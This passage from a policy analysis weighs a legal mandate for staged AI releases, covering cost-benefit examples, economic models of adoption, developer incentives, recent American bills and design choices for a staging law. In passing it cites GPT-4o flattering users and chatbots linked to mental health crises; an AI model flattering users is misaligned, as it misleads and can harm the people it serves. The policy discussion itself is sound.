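| | *a* = 25% | *a* = 50% | *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 30% | −124 | −50 | +69 |
| *d* = 60% | −50 | +99 | +337 |
| *d* = 90% | +25 | +248 | +604 |

In this example, a stage is worth its cost only if *d* × *a* is above 20%. If developers acted on one finding in five, a stage that detected every failure would only break even.

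Improving the lower of *d* and *a* does more good, and in AI previews the lower one appears to be *a*. Of the seven failures examined earlier, five were visible during a limited release, and developers kept two of those five from reaching the next group of users. These cases are too few and too selective to give real rates, but taken at face value they put *d* at 71% and *a* at 40%, barely enough to justify the stage in the example. Detecting every failure would then increase the harm prevented by 40%, while acting on every detected failure would increase it by 150%. A law should therefore put more effort into making developers act on bad findings than into making previews larger.

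Beyond some length, a stage also costs more than it saves. If a second month raised *d* from 60% to 75%, with *a* still at 50%, the harm prevented would rise to about $371 million, but the cost of delay would double to $396 million. If only one release in 20 had a serious hidden failure, *d* × *a* would have to be above 40% for a one-month stage to be worth its cost. Staging is thus easiest to justify for releases that change a lot and could do great harm.

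### What economic models imply for staging

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a risky technology, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover its harms and whether anyone can undo its release.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a policy very close to staged deployment. A developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or to a limited group, whose use may reveal harm to other people. In a second period, the system either goes to everyone or leaves the market. The developer bears little of the harm to others and expects that harm to be smaller than the regulator does.

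This optimism weakens liability. Suppose the regulator expects a release to do $1 billion of harm, while the developer sincerely expects $100 million. Even if the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, the developer will still compare its profits with the smaller figure and may launch when it shouldn't. An upfront tax would have to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. The regulator can avoid both problems by capping the number of users in the first period and then approving or withdrawing the system based on the results. In an earlier version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) concluded that the best policy needed liability as well as mandatory testing, but in the 2026 version the cap and the later decision are enough.

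The best number of early users in the model is

*μ* = *κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N* / *κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*.

Here *N* is the number of eventual users and *κ* is the number of users needed to reveal the harm for certain. *Λ* compares the expected gain from learning about the harm with the expected loss from early use, and *α* describes how the chance of learning grows with the number of users. In a hypothetical example where *N* is 100 million, *κ* is 10 million, *α* is 0.5 and *Λ* is 0.05, the best stage has 625,000 users and a 25% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that ignores most of the harm to others will have a higher *Λ*, and if its *Λ* is twice as high, it will choose a stage with 2.5 million users. A mandate may therefore need to limit the size of a stage as well as require one.

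The result depends on being able to reverse the release. If a release can't be reversed, early use comes too late to inform the decision, and the regulator should simply allow or forbid it. Downloadable models are roughly in this position. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the results of the first stage, but Cruise withheld the most important part of its crash from regulators.

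*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops that second assumption. It looks for the policy that gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the developer privately learns. That policy is a hard limit on expansion, with no additional tax below it. Without a limit, each month without an incident might make a developer just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. The regulator can raise the limit over time, but only as its own evidence improves. This is a good argument for a numerical cap, and for giving the regulator enough technical staff to form its own view.

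Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend much slower adoption. In their model, each industry chooses when to adopt a new technology that may prove disastrous, and some industries cannot switch back after a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the main example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, expect it to take 20 years on average. Ten years without a disaster lower that chance only to about 13%. Full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, partly because a more capable technology would do more damage.

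Those figures are illustrations, and they assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many of them use the technology. That assumption removes much of the reason for a stage, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may teach something. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that people learn through use. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the adoption, because harms are exposed sooner.

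Gans's assumption fits failures like Bing Chat's strange replies, which emerged when many people held long conversations. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits harms that take years to develop regardless of the number of users. They also find that keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks lower can help. A staging law could do something similar by gradually widening the permitted uses as well as the number of users. For example, it could allow a model to draft letters long before allowing it to help run a power station.

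*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares approval before sale, forced withdrawal afterwards and liability for harm. In its model, a firm pays for tests before launch, and more evidence arrives once the product is on sale. Without rules, the firm would launch immediately and never withdraw. The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, the regulator should control approval and withdrawal, and use liability to discourage firms from testing weak products for too long in the hope of approval. If it is large, the regulator should drop liability and relax the standards for approval and withdrawal, because firms would otherwise give up on useful products too early.

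In Henry and colleagues' model, a regulator needs more confidence to approve a product than to leave it on sale. It might, for example, require 90% confidence for approval but order withdrawal only below 60%, since withdrawal is final and continued sales provide more evidence. The model does not cap the number of users after approval. A cap would give the regulator a useful third choice when its confidence is between those two levels, which is to hold the number of users steady until the evidence becomes clearer.

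### Whether developers would stage enough without a law

Competition is the usual reason to doubt that developers would stage releases voluntarily. A developer that waits a month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A mandate removes that fear, at least among the companies it covers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 without a limited stage, and OpenAI planned to do the same with GPT-5.6, although both companies had staged earlier products.

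Developers also have little incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, such as fraud victims. Guerreiro and colleagues add that the problem gets worse when users overlook harm to themselves, because those users will pay as much for a harmful product as for a safe one. GPT-4o's flattery, which users liked, is an example of such harm.

There is a reasonable case against a mandate. Developers already run some limited releases voluntarily, and a 30-day legal minimum could persuade a developer that 30 days is enough when it might otherwise have run a year-long trial, as Google did. In the draft bill *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) argues that ordinary negligence law suits a fast-changing technology better than licences or fixed rules. In separate work on regulating innovation, Gans finds that liability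 after harm works better than restrictions beforehand in many situations. Under liability, a developer can choose a two-day trial for one product and a six-month trial for another.

But liability works only if victims can show what caused their injury and the company can pay. It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a mental health crisis, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

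The sixth premise therefore holds in part. Developers often run limited releases voluntarily, but they are less reliable at acting on what those releases reveal. Voluntary staging reduces the benefit a law would add. If developers would have staged 70% of releases equally well without a law, the average gain in the earlier example falls from $99 million to about $30 million per release, before subtracting paperwork costs. A law that required developers to act on the findings could increase that gain by also raising *a* for the 70% of releases they would have staged anyway.

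### What a mandate could cost besides delay

The $2 in the example reflects only the convenience of a better model, but delay can also cause harm. Organisations outside Project Glasswing, for instance, had to wait for a model that could have helped them repair their software.

Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Large companies also have many existing customers to recruit for a stage, and officials may listen to them more. Stan reports that the White House showed its 2026 review framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

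Early access is valuable, so whoever chooses the first users can do favours. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors may gain customers as well as security. Officials who can veto a developer's partners could reward political allies or punish critics, and outsiders would find this hard to prove if the list of partners were secret.

Passing a gate may also lead people to believe a product is safer than the evidence shows, and perhaps protect its developer from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues describe how the US Supreme Court sided with the manufacturer of an approved medical device in 2008, but ruled a year later that FDA approval did not shield a drug maker from claims under state law. In their model, such a shield is justified only when a product greatly benefits people other than the firm. An AI law should state that passing a gate does not prove the developer took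 reasonable care.

### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

Some people would go further and require proof of safety before any release. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could sell the model only after it had met every requirement. *Certified Safe* acknowledges serious obstacles, including writing a complete list, designing reliable experiments, and stopping a developer from using an unapproved model internally.

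Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that regulators would struggle to define the product, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, that the risks may spread, and that many companies contribute to a finished AI system. They suggest that better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable, and do not reject it altogether.

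Staging addresses the objection about unknown harms fairly well, because a limited release can reveal problems nobody thought to list. It does less to address the other objections. A developer may change the product every week, a customer may connect it to new tools, and a computer virus written with a model's help won't stay among the first 10,000 users. Drug regulators also have decades of experience judging trials, while an AI regulator would have to develop its standards as it went along. A sensible mandate would begin with a modest staging requirement and require proof of safety before release only for dangers where even one failure would be unacceptable.

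### American proposals of 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals would let the government stop a release, but a capped first stage is not among their main duties.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025, comes closest to compulsory testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers could not deploy a covered model, or publish it for download, without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

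Ball's draft bill would apply its safety rules to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. They would have to publish how they stage access, for example through a limited preview followed by wider release once the model meets set criteria. The bill would not require them to stage releases, but the public could see what they had promised.

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with support from both parties. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers continuously, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill was still in a House committee in September.

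*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a similar power that month. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

Anthropic has promoted its own draft bill, which would let the government block a release only if it risked $1 billion in damage or the death or injury of more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. PolicyRisk gives almost the same threshold for the FRONTIER Act. That threshold may be reasonable for an emergency ban, but it is far too high for an ordinary gate between deployment stages. Even the mental health crises that reporters linked to ChatGPT might not have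 met it. The state laws won't fill this gap either, including Illinois's, which has the same focus as California's and New York's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The choices a staging law would have to make

A law that did require stages would have to settle at least ten questions. The table gives two options for each.

| Question | One option | Another option | What the choice trades |
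|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Models above a computing threshold | Systems with many users or risky abilities | Certainty for developers against a closer match to the danger |
| What cap on exposure? | A fixed number of users | A limit that the regulator adjusts | Predictability against a better fit for each product |
| How long, at least? | A set number of days | A set amount of use | A known launch date against enough evidence |
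| Who goes first? | Partners the developer picks | Volunteers drawn by lot | Security against fairness and ordinary use |
| What must developers report? | Serious incidents | Incidents, plus supervised access to logs | Privacy and low cost against finding what the developer missed |
| What is the test at the gate? | Numerical limits set in advance | A judgement of all the evidence | Consistency against room for surprises |
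| Who decides? | A government agency | A licensed private evaluator | Public accountability against speed |
| What if the regulator is silent? | The release widens after a deadline | The release waits | Less delay against fewer unreviewed releases |
| How does rollback work? | Automatically, at a set failure rate | By order, after a hearing | Speed against fewer false alarms |
| Which updates need a new stage? | All of them | Only large changes | Thoroughness against quick improvements |

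### Which releases to cover

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. This threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the total before training starts. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to harms such as emotional dependence, which a small companion chatbot could also cause. A law could use the computing threshold for dangerous abilities and add a second test based on the number of users, which would cover popular products and exempt most small firms.

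A mandate must also define carefully which updates need a full staged release. If the test is only whether a change is "substantial", a company could easily argue that a change like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery was not. California's rules for driverless cars avoid some of this argument by listing the changes that need new approval. An AI law could list new tools, new groups of users and changes to what training rewards. Other updates could get the short trial suggested earlier, and even an urgent security fix could go to a small group for an hour first.

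### How to run the stage

A fixed period is easy to plan around, but a developer could satisfy it with a preview that hardly anyone uses. A required amount of use could be met too quickly. In the earlier example of sexual content, the developer needed 235,000 replies from the new model. With 30,000 people each sending ten messages a day, that would take less than a day, while with 1,000 people it would take 24 days. The law should require a minimum amount of use and a minimum number of days, and make developers keep following early users after access widens.

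Drawing those users by lot from a pool of volunteers would leave officials and developers with fewer favours to give, bring in more ordinary users, and provide a comparison group among the volunteers still waiting. The main exception is a model that could do serious damage if misused, which should go to vetted partners first. Publishing a list of those partners, with reasons for any refusal, would make favouritism easier to spot.

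The cap could start at a fixed number and rise based on the regulator's evidence, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The regulator needs more evidence than the developer's own incident reports, and could get it from, for example, the supervised studies of conversation logs suggested earlier.

### How to make the decision

Developers should set their main numerical limits before the stage begins, with the regulator's agreement. One limit might be that the new model gives dangerous medical advice no more often than the old one, within a stated margin. These limits won't cover every failure, so the regulator also needs the power to hold a release for a serious problem that nobody predicted, provided it publishes its reasons.

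Private evaluators may work faster than a new agency, but Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. That condition would be hard to enforce because an evaluator that fails a model may lose a customer. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the agency could assign the evaluators and make the final decision itself. Congress would first need to give an agency that job. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would formally establish the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

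Deadlines matter because regulators have their own reasons to wait. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) shows that an official who expects others to judge the decision later may delay a product even when no new evidence is coming. The first American drug-safety law, in 1938, gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug, and *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If an AI regulator missed its deadline, the law could let the developer take a limited step, say from 1% of users to 10%, but still require a decision before full release. Officials would then have to give reasons for holding back a harmless product, and a dangerous one could not reach everyone just because an overworked office missed a deadline.

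Rolling back a new version should be quicker than approving it. Developers could keep the previous version running throughout the stage and return users to it when failures cross a threshold, such as seven violations where the old model would have produced two. The hearing could come afterwards, while the new version stayed off the market. The drug natalizumab was kept off the market during its review, but Makena stayed on sale while its hearing was pending. Withdrawal would be much easier on chatbot users than on patients, because the users would still have the previous model.
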